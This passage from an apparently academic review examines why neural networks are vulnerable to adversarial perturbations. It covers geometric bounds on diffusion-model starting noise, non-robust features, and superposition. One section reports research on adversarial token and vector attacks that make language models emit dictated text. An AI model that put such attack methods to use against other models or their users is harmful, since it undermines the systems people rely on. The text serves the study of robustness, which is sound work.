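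Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real classifiers, using a small generator with 100 random inputs to imitate CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The limit implied that perturbations of at most 10 per cent of an image's length as a vector would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Two standard networks reached that failure rate with perturbations of about 0.02 per cent, and an adversarially trained one with 0.2 per cent. The limit is probably loose, but the trained networks were 50 to 500 times as fragile as it required. When the researchers measured distances between the random inputs instead, which removes the assumption about smoothness, the gap shrank to a factor of between four and six.

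### The starting noise of a diffusion model

When a diffusion model is given only a prompt, it starts from numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the distribution of these inputs is known exactly. An early Stable Diffusion model draws 16,384 numbers (4 by 64 by 64) to make a 512 by 512 picture.

Fix the prompt and choose any yes-or-no definition of failure, such as a picture with no cat in it when the prompt asked for a cat. Let $p$ be the share of noises that fail. The Gaussian isoperimetric theorem, which is also the basis of Fawzi and colleagues' proof, then guarantees that the share of noises within distance $s$ of a failing one is at least

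$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+s\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. If 1 per cent of noises fail, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is −2.33, so a distance of 2.33 is enough to reach at least half of all noises. A typical noise has a length of $\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 128, which makes this a change of less than 2 per cent.

| Share of noises that fail | Distance that reaches at least half of all noises | Distance that reaches at least 99 per cent |
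|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1 per cent | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |

These figures come from a theorem, not an experiment. They hold for any denoiser, trained or untrained, and don't depend on the number of dimensions. SDXL normally starts from a vector of 65,536 numbers with a typical length of 256, so the same distances are half as large relative to that length. If the model adds fresh noise during generation, those numbers also count as part of the input.

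A random step of the same length would hardly ever reach a failure. Failures are hardest to reach when they fill everything beyond a flat boundary, and in that case only movement towards the boundary brings an input closer to failure. A random step of length 2.33 in 16,384 dimensions typically moves about 0.02 in that direction. The geometric explanation for why chosen changes work where random ones don't is therefore the same as the linear one.

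The closest experiment is in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), which started from random noises and simple prompts such as "A photo of a cat" and searched for changes to the noise that made the named object disappear or come out distorted. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed a real failure in 80.7 per cent of searches. Only 12.7 per cent of the noises that caused failures looked statistically unusual, so the model might well have drawn most of them by itself. Distorted pictures came from connected regions of noise rather than isolated points. The search also worked on two other diffusion models, GLIDE and DeepFloyd, and on StyleGAN-XL, which isn't a diffusion model.

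This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test the distances it gives, because Liu and colleagues let every number in the noise change by up to 1. With 16,384 numbers, that allows a change of length 128, as long as the noise itself. They also found that, for five kinds of object that were difficult for the models, random noises failed 2.7 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent on version 1.5 and 50.5 per cent on GLIDE. At those rates, at least half of all noises must lie within about 1.9 of a failure on version 2.1 and 1.3 on version 1.5. A proper test would involve searching for the shortest change that makes each noise fail and comparing its length with these limits. If the measured distances were much shorter, the models would be more fragile than geometry requires, like Fawzi and colleagues' classifiers.

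The same experiments show that a nearby failure can be hard to find. Ordinary PGD, with gradients computed back through the whole generation process, found confirmed failures in only 12.5 per cent of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Because the gradients faded over the many denoising steps, Liu and colleagues had to add a shortcut from the starting noise to a later step. The theorem guarantees that some starting noise within a certain distance causes a failure, but it doesn't show in which direction to search.

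### Photographs, prompts and degrees of failure

Someone who protects a photograph changes its pixels, not the generator's starting noise, and the result is usually unlike anything a camera would produce. The theorems about spheres and smooth generators, however, both concern failures among ordinary inputs. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements suggest that this difference matters. On CIFAR-10, fooling the two standard networks took changes 20 to 30 times as large when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. Most of the networks' fragility therefore involved images outside the ordinary range, and the error rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to it.

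Prompts raise a different problem, because an attacker can't change a token slightly. Shafahi and colleagues have a version of their theorem for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, which is more like replacing words. But it still assumes that inputs are fairly evenly spread, and sensible prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of tokens. Geometry also gives no obvious reason why Shahgir and colleagues could turn humans into robots but not the reverse. A geometric explanation would require far more suffixes to lead to robots than to humans, and that imbalance would itself need explaining.

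The theorems also need a sharp line between success and failure, whereas people judge generated pictures by degree. If a strict viewer rejects 10 per cent of a model's pictures and a lenient one rejects 0.1 per cent, the distance within which half of all noise inputs have a failure rises from 1.28 to 3.09, though the model is the same. FID is even harder to use with these theorems because it describes a whole collection of pictures and doesn't mark any single input as a failure.

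Even where its premises hold, the geometric explanation can't show which component is at fault. The starting-noise result treats everything between the noise and the finished picture as one function, so replacing the denoiser or the decoder wouldn't change the guaranteed distances as long as the overall failure rate stayed the same. The result therefore can't explain why Xue and colleagues found the encoder to be more fragile than the denoiser.

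### How many numbers the attacker controls

Researchers have also proposed geometric explanations for attacks on language models, which are relevant to image prompts because a text encoder is a similar kind of network. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied strings of tokens that disrupt GPT-2, a small language model, whatever text accompanies them. They found signs that the vectors for these strings approximate the meaning of the region of text on which the attack was trained. This explanation concerns where particular attacks lie and doesn't depend on concentration of measure.

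In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposed that vulnerability depends on how many input dimensions the attacker controls compared with how many output dimensions they want to determine. An image classifier takes thousands of pixel values and chooses among perhaps ten classes. With so many dimensions, the regions of input space assigned to each class can all border one another near almost any image. If the output had more dimensions than the input, most regions would have no common border.

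Language models let Fort vary both sides of the ratio. He changed the vectors for the first $a$ tokens of a text and measured the longest continuation, $t_{\max}$, that he could dictate word for word in half of his attempts. The relation was close to a straight line:

$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ was over 100 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so an attacker who controlled a single token's vector could dictate more than 100 tokens of output. Across the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed between 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output. Replacing whole tokens gave much less control. On the smallest Pythia model, the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one. Measured in bits, though, this took less input than controlling vectors, about eight bits for each bit of output, because a token carries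 far fewer bits than a vector. Fort had predicted that token attacks would be about 500 times weaker than vector attacks, and they were about 200 times weaker.

Fort tested three families of language models, and Subhash and colleagues tested GPT-2, but none of these is the text encoder of an image generator. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They added one optimised vector, which needn't correspond to any real word, to the end of a prompt. In 87.5 per cent of searches they found a vector that made the requested object disappear from most pictures, whereas randomly chosen vectors never did. This large effect from a single unrestricted vector is consistent with Fort's account, but they didn't vary the number of dimensions they controlled, so the experiment doesn't test the ratio.

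The numbers are at least plausible for prompts. A five-token suffix carries about 78 bits. At eight bits of input per bit of output, that would be enough to choose among several hundred kinds of object, though far too few to determine every detail of a picture. However, suffixes of equal length carry the same number of bits, so this account can't explain the one-sided results for humans and robots either.

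The ratio fits the image side of a latent diffusion model better. Someone who perturbs a photograph for Stable Diffusion controls 48 pixel values for each number in the encoder's output. The denoiser's noise prediction has exactly as many numbers as the latent it takes in. On this account, the encoder should be much easier to steer than the denoiser, and Xue and colleagues reported that it is.

That agreement is weak evidence, partly because Fort measured how much of the output an attacker can dictate with changes of any size, so his results don't show how small a perturbation can be. The enlarged digits are also a reason not to rely on the ratio alone. Copying pixels gives the attacker many more numbers to control, but Shafahi and colleagues proved that it doesn't make the best possible classifier any easier to fool.

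## Non-robust features: attacks exploit patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns a network learns from its training images are a cause of its vulnerability to attacks, whereas the linear and geometric accounts give those patterns little importance. For example, photographs of cats might contain a faint, fine-grained texture that photographs of dogs lack. People can't see it, but a network trained only to get the labels right can learn to use it. An attacker who replaces the texture with one typical of dogs then changes the network's answer without visibly changing the image. A non-robust feature is a pattern of this kind, which predicts the label in ordinary images but which a small perturbation can reverse or erase.

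The theory concerns classifiers trained on labelled images, and the evidence for it there is good. Most parts of an image generator learn without labels, so it is much less clear what the theory would mean for a generator.

### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. One example is a function that measures how furry an image looks. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above 0, if

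$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho$$

This means that $f$ tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above 0, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image from the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ge\gamma$$

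A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

For a linear feature with weights $w$ and a budget of $e$ per pixel, the left side of the second condition is the usefulness minus $e\sum_i|w_i|$. That sum also appears in the linear argument, where many tiny aligned changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues add that training produces such weights because the pattern helps predict the label and the usual training loss treats robust and fragile patterns the same.

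Researchers have worked out exactly how attacks exploit fragile patterns when the data consist of two normally distributed classes. Suppose two independent numbers describe each image. The first averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The second number alone classifies 98 per cent of images correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the first, and the best classifier gives the second 40 times the weight of the first. If an attacker lowers the second number by 0.2, the classifier labels a typical A image as B, while the same change to the first number makes almost no difference.

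The vulnerability arises because the classifier and the attacker's budget measure distance differently. The classifier in effect measures a change relative to how much images naturally vary in that direction, while the budget treats all directions alike. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also depend on directions in which images hardly vary, but a boundary can tilt along such a direction even if the direction carries no information about the class. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, the fragile direction is informative, and a classifier that doesn't use it loses accuracy. Robust training makes the classifier act as if images varied more in that direction than they do, which lowers the weight it gives that direction.

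### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and a normally trained classifier. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, found a small perturbation that made the classifier predict that class, and relabelled the perturbed image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

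The new classifier did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. If the perturbations had exploited meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful. The table also gives results for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
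| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that version every dog gets the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what people see could fit the training labels perfectly but would get almost every test image wrong.

The online journal *Distill* published replies from several groups, and even the initially sceptical critics replicated the findings, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the version with random targets. Small perturbations can also slightly strengthen visible features associated with the new label, and a linear model using only robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets it reached 6.81 per cent, which is worse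 than guessing, so the objection doesn't apply to that stronger result. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the same test to five sets of medical images and found that useful non-robust features are widespread there too.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, they started with a randomly chosen picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained classifier responded to both in the same way. They then gave the altered picture the training image's label. In principle, the altered pictures contain only features that a robust classifier uses. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure using a normally trained classifier to make the pictures, a new network trained on those pictures still classified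 well but had almost no robustness.

This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent accuracy under attack, while ordinary training on the "robust" pictures gave 2.0 per cent. They found that these pictures still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap. Cleaning the data this way therefore removes only a small part of the vulnerability, but that may be because the cleaning is incomplete, not because the theory is wrong.

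### Shared patterns and private flaws

The theory suggests that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns misleads all of them. It also explains how an attacker can find the shared perturbations that Fawzi and colleagues proved exist. If two models have learned the same patterns, the attacker can follow the gradient of one to find a perturbation that fools both.

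To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures made with one classifier, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Some adversarial examples exploit flaws in a single network and contain nothing that another network could learn from. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. With perturbations limited to 8/255, ordinary PGD examples also fooled a newly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time, while his did so only 0.8 per cent of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment. Training on his examples gave 2.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7 per cent for PGD examples.

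He also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile patterns. His images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels, it failed at 0.01.

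In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted these results but said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's flaws won't be enough to prevent them while such features exist. Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones networks couldn't learn from.

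His objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define another function that agrees with it on every real image but differs on images very close to them. Every dataset therefore contains useful non-robust features under the formal definition, and the important question is which of these functions a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea, but argue that their experiments show more than the definition does.

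Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether an attack exploits a flaw in one network or a pattern that other networks also learn. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a flaw in the attacked network, and a value near 1 means that the copies also respond as if the image had changed class. When perturbations were limited to a small size, a sizeable fraction of successful attacks exploited flaws. Above a certain size limit, most attacks changed features that the copies shared.

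The two kinds of perturbation also differ in how well they withstand changes to the image. At 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1 per cent of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, whereas 85.7 per cent of the examples made not to transfer went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think real attacks lie on a continuum between these two kinds.

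Protective perturbations for image generators look more like the shared kind, since they tend to have larger budgets and some survive cropping or transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion. This is only an analogy, though, because Crawford and colleagues measured classifiers of small images.

### Are a classifier's fragile features any use to a diffusion model?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns that help a classifier also help models that learn without labels. Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, they made a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They then trained four kinds of model on each:

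- a supervised classifier;
- a contrastive model, which learns to represent two altered copies of a picture alike;
- a masked-image model, which fills in hidden patches;
- DDPM, a pixel-space diffusion model.

To find out what each model had learned, they added a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Their measure, relative usefulness, is

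$$RU(g,D,T)=\frac{U(g,D,T)}{U(D,T)}$$

Here $U(g,D,T)$ is the probe's accuracy when training method $T$ has access only to features $g$ of dataset $D$, and $U(D,T)$ is its accuracy when the same method learns from the original images. The published scores are:

| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
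| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the diffusion model kept 86 per cent of its usefulness with robust features and 14 per cent with non-robust ones. The drop on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 83 to 51 per cent, and 51 per cent is well above chance. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method rather than "real" features of the images.

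Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked classifiers built on the four kinds of model. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same. Part of this gap depended on the loss the attack targeted. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a classifier was right 78.51 per cent of the time without an attack. Attacking the contrastive loss lowered its accuracy only to 70.31 per cent, but pushing the image's representation away from its original value lowered it to 33.20 per cent, and attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.78 per cent. They accept that the distinction between methods "is not absolute".

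Their conclusion is stronger than the main experiment justifies. Each non-robust image looked like a randomly chosen picture, and only a perturbation with a length of at most 0.5 matched the label. If brightness typically varies by a quarter of its range, that perturbation makes up about 0.1 per cent of the squared variation in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 per cent in a Tiny-ImageNet image. A diffusion model is trained to model the whole picture, so representing such a faint pattern reduces its error very little, however well the pattern predicts the class. The robust images had no such limit on how far they could change. The difference in scores may therefore reflect how much of the picture's variation each kind of feature accounts for, as well as how "real" it is.

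The word "real" also has two meanings in this dispute. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it predicts the labels of ordinary photographs, and the relabelling experiment shows that some fragile patterns do. Li and colleagues score a pattern by its worst result across training methods and call it truly useful only if every method can learn from it, so a pattern that predicts labels can easily fail their test.

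The training method alone does not seem to determine whether perturbations transfer between models. In Park and colleagues' test, PhotoGuard's perturbations failed on SDXL, which is also a latent diffusion model.

### Fragile features in diffusion models

The features in Li and colleagues' main experiment came from a supervised classifier, so the low scores don't show that diffusion models lack fragile features of their own. In an appendix, the researchers looked for such features directly. They started with random noise or an unrelated image and made small changes until the diffusion model, given a noisy copy, would restore a chosen target image instead. They then labelled each result with its target's class and trained all four kinds of model on these images.

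A new diffusion model reached 31.08 per cent accuracy when the search began from noise, and 39.41 per cent when it began from an image. The other three scored between about 10 and 18 per cent. The dataset was apparently CIFAR-10, so guessing would give 10 per cent. This is the closest that work on generative models comes to the relabelling experiment, and it suggests that diffusion models learn fragile patterns that a second diffusion model can use. However, the effect is much weaker than in classifiers, and the test covered only one small pixel-space diffusion model.

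Later papers sometimes overlook this appendix. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites Li and colleagues as showing that non-robust features are useful only with supervised training. It then examines whether such features also mislead classifiers on unaltered photographs, and identifies ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones.

Another way to look for fragility is to attack a classifier that relies on a diffusion model's internal features. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, did this with diffusion models trained without labels. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which used an attention layer on top of the frozen diffusion model, gave these results at different amounts of added noise:

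| Noise step | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 2% |
| 30 | 85% | 25% |
| 90 | 73% | 39% |

The features were informative and very fragile at low noise, but became less informative and harder to attack with more noise. This is expected if faint, fine detail helps the model at low noise and disappears at high noise. But random noise can also make an attack's gradients less reliable, so some of the apparent robustness may come from weak attacks.

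The results are less favourable under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Yagoda and colleagues' linear classifiers fell to 4 or 5 per cent accuracy, and Li and colleagues' linear probe on a diffusion model fell to 3.41 per cent. Yagoda and colleagues report 46 to 56 per cent for their attention-based classifiers, but those figures are doubtful because they are higher than the accuracy under APGD alone, one of the attacks that AutoAttack combines. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) calls diffusion features "partially robust", which seems fair if the emphasis is on "partially".

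### What counts as useful when there are no labels?

A feature is useful to a classifier if it helps predict a label, but in a generator, whether a feature is useful depends on the task each component was trained for.

An image encoder is trained with its decoder to reproduce its input image, so we can call a feature useful if it lowers the reconstruction error. By this definition, fragile patterns should matter less than they do in a classifier. If a faint pattern accounts for a thousandth of the squared variation between images, leaving it out adds at most about a thousandth of that variation to the squared error, whereas a classifier might sort every image correctly using the same pattern. Yet Xue and colleagues found that the encoder is the fragile part of Stable Diffusion, so usefulness for pixel reconstruction doesn't explain its weakness well. Stable Diffusion's developers also trained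 the autoencoder to make its output resemble the original in a classifier's internal layers, which could have given the encoder some of a classifier's sensitivity.

Engstrom and colleagues provide a measure of fragility that needs no labels. For any layer $f$, it is

$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2}{\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\,\|f(x)-f(u)\|_2}$$

where $x$ and $u$ are images drawn at random and $\Delta(x)$ is again the set of permitted perturbations. A value of 1 means that a small perturbation can move the layer's output as far as swapping the photograph for an unrelated one. They used it to study style transfer, an older technique for repainting one picture in the style of another, but it would apply to an image encoder without modification. It expresses the same mismatch of distances as the example with two numbers.

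But $R$ measures only how fragile a layer is, not whether the fragile directions carry useful information, which is how the theory distinguishes a feature from a bug. A high $R$ would fit equally well with steep weights or with Gorton and Lewis's proposal that features interfere because the network stores them in overlapping directions.

The original definition fits a text encoder better. CLIP learns to match captions with images, so the matching image serves as the label, and a pattern in a caption is useful if it helps to identify that image. It is hard to define a small change to a prompt. Adding "robot" should change the picture, so the definition would have to permit only additions that a reader would consider irrelevant. A non-robust feature might then be a string that means nothing to people but often accompanies one kind of image, such as a fragment of a product code found in captions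 for toy robots.

Researchers could test this with a version of the relabelling experiment. They would collect prompts with successful adversarial suffixes, pair each one with an image of the attack's target, and train a new text encoder on those pairs alone. If this encoder could match ordinary captions with images, the suffixes would contain real associations from the training data; otherwise, the suffixes would more likely exploit flaws in one particular encoder. Researchers would have to exclude suffixes that name the target or something close to it, because the new encoder could learn from their plain meaning, much as Goh's linear model learned from visible features.

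## Superposition: overlapping features interfere

A network may be easy to attack because of how it stores the features it has learned, even if no single feature is fragile. A layer with 20 units can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but training may favor representing 100 features. The layer can do this by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then slightly interferes with the others, and an attacker can make many of these small effects add up.

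In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks became easier to attack as more features overlapped. Later experiments on small networks mostly support this finding, but the evidence from full-sized image classifiers is mixed. There appears to be no published test on an image generator.

### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

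In this account, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents by a direction. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ units and then restore it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. To recover that feature, the network measures how far $h$ points along $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and sets any negative result to zero. If every direction has length 1, the reading before the bias and the threshold is

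$$w_i\cdot h=x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

The sum is the interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer can store at most $m$ features that way.

How much features interfere in a network depends on how sparse they are, meaning how often they are absent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two units. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Sparse features interfere less because they rarely occur together, and a slightly negative bias can remove small errors. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number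 of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### What overlap is worth to an attacker

The biases suit ordinary inputs, which contain few features. An attacker can change almost all the features slightly, choosing each change to raise the reading of one target.

Suppose that 100 feature vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. For each feature, the squared overlaps with all 100 features, itself included, add up to

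$$\sum_{j=1}^{100}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2=\frac{100}{20}=5$$

The feature's overlap with itself accounts for 1, which leaves 4 for the other 99, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. If the attacker may change $x$ by a total length of $B$, the best choice is to change each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target:

$$\delta_j=\frac{B}{\sqrt5}\,(w_i\cdot w_j),\qquad w_i\cdot W\delta=\sqrt5\,B\approx2.24B$$

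Without overlap, the same budget would move the reading by $B$. With overlap, changing the target feature contributes $0.45B$ of the rise, and changing 99 other features by about $0.09B$ each contributes the remaining $1.79B$. If the budget instead limits each feature separately to a change of $e$, the reading can move by up to about $21e$, compared with $e$ without overlap.

A random change of length $B$ typically moves the reading by $0.22B$ with this much overlap and by $0.1B$ with none. The best change is ten times as effective as a random one in both cases, and the linear argument already explains this advantage without overlap. Overlap makes the total effect larger and determines which combinations of changes are dangerous. The bias and threshold may also filter out the $0.22B$ disturbance from a random change but not the $2.24B$ disturbance from the best one.

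Gorton and Lewis argue that this could explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since the attacker is changing many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They also expect errors to build up through a network, because each layer passes its errors to the next.

Elhage and colleagues tested their networks by changing inputs by one tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Even unlimited training data wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness, because overlapping storage can still be the best solution. The team was "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice, and noted that there were good explanations of adversarial examples that didn't involve it.

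### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to networks with 100 features and 20 units. They couldn't set the overlap directly, so they trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, from every feature always present to each feature present a tenth of the time. Sparser data produced more overlap, and the models with more overlap were generally easier to attack.

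Vulnerability dipped, however, where the features formed antipodal pairs, meaning pairs that point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and raising one pushes the other's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes the error.

Varying the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure the attacks, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis think this should make the sparser models look more robust, but they found that those models were less robust. They also tested how robustness affects superposition by training new models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack than the ordinary models. In one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice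 as much interference as the robust one.

This second experiment shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, but not that the reduction made the models robust. Many of the models were more robust than their amount of overlap would predict, so either the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, or adversarial training also helps in some other way. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition, but to remove it entirely they needed attacks 80 per cent as long as the input.

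Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, an image classifier of practical size. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that a layer with more superposition should be harder to rebuild. Among classifiers trained against attacks of different strengths, the more robust ones had lower rebuilding errors for the same number of dictionary entries.

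This evidence is indirect, and it shows only how the proxy for superposition changes with robustness. The researchers had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and test whether robustness changed too. They couldn't think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower the error, but a robust network may keep less detail about each image, which would make its activity easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlapped less.

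They also counted the dictionary entries that each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 entries on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, as the theory predicts. But images attacked with FGSM, which takes a single step, activated only 128. The experiment didn't include images with random noise, so it can't show whether unusual inputs in general activate more entries.

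### Robust training can also add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a result that conflicts with the simple version of the theory. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features instead of measuring the error. If $p_i$ is the share of the autoencoder's total activity that belongs to dictionary entry $i$, the effective number of features is

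$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

$F$ is 40 when forty entries are equally active, and lower when a few of them dominate. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer. On toy models whose true overlap was known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that overlap.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not reduce superposition everywhere, though it should if superposition causes vulnerability. Training increased the number of features by up to 100 per cent on simple two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. That increase disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that networks become robust by adding features if they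 have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

This could be compatible with the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis, who used ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes. But the two teams also measured different things, and neither measured overlap itself. $F$ depends on how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, so it can rise even when harmful interference does not. Bereska and colleagues describe it as a proxy and advise using it only for comparisons. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results really disagree.

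### Fragile patterns or fragile storage?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features, the useful but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. He used the same toy model with 100 features and 20 units, and made 30 features robust and 70 non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces overlap by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

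The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length. That is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data, or about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have, so an attacker could erase any weak feature or create a false one. Ignoring a weak feature also added very little to the network's error, since its squared size was one 900th of a strong one's. The experiment shows that a network may drop weak features under attack, but it doesn't show that the non-robust features in photographs are weak in this sense, and Elimadi calls his version of them an approximation. However, he also found that networks dropped more features in adversarial training than in ordinary training even when all 100 features had the same strength.

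In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those the network uses for its decision. Fragility then depends on both the images and how the network stores the feature.

They tested this on an artificial task in which each input holds separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The correct answer for an attacked input can therefore be recalculated exactly, and an attack counted only if that answer stayed the same. For a linear network with encoder $W_e$ and class directions $w_j$, the best change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

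$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

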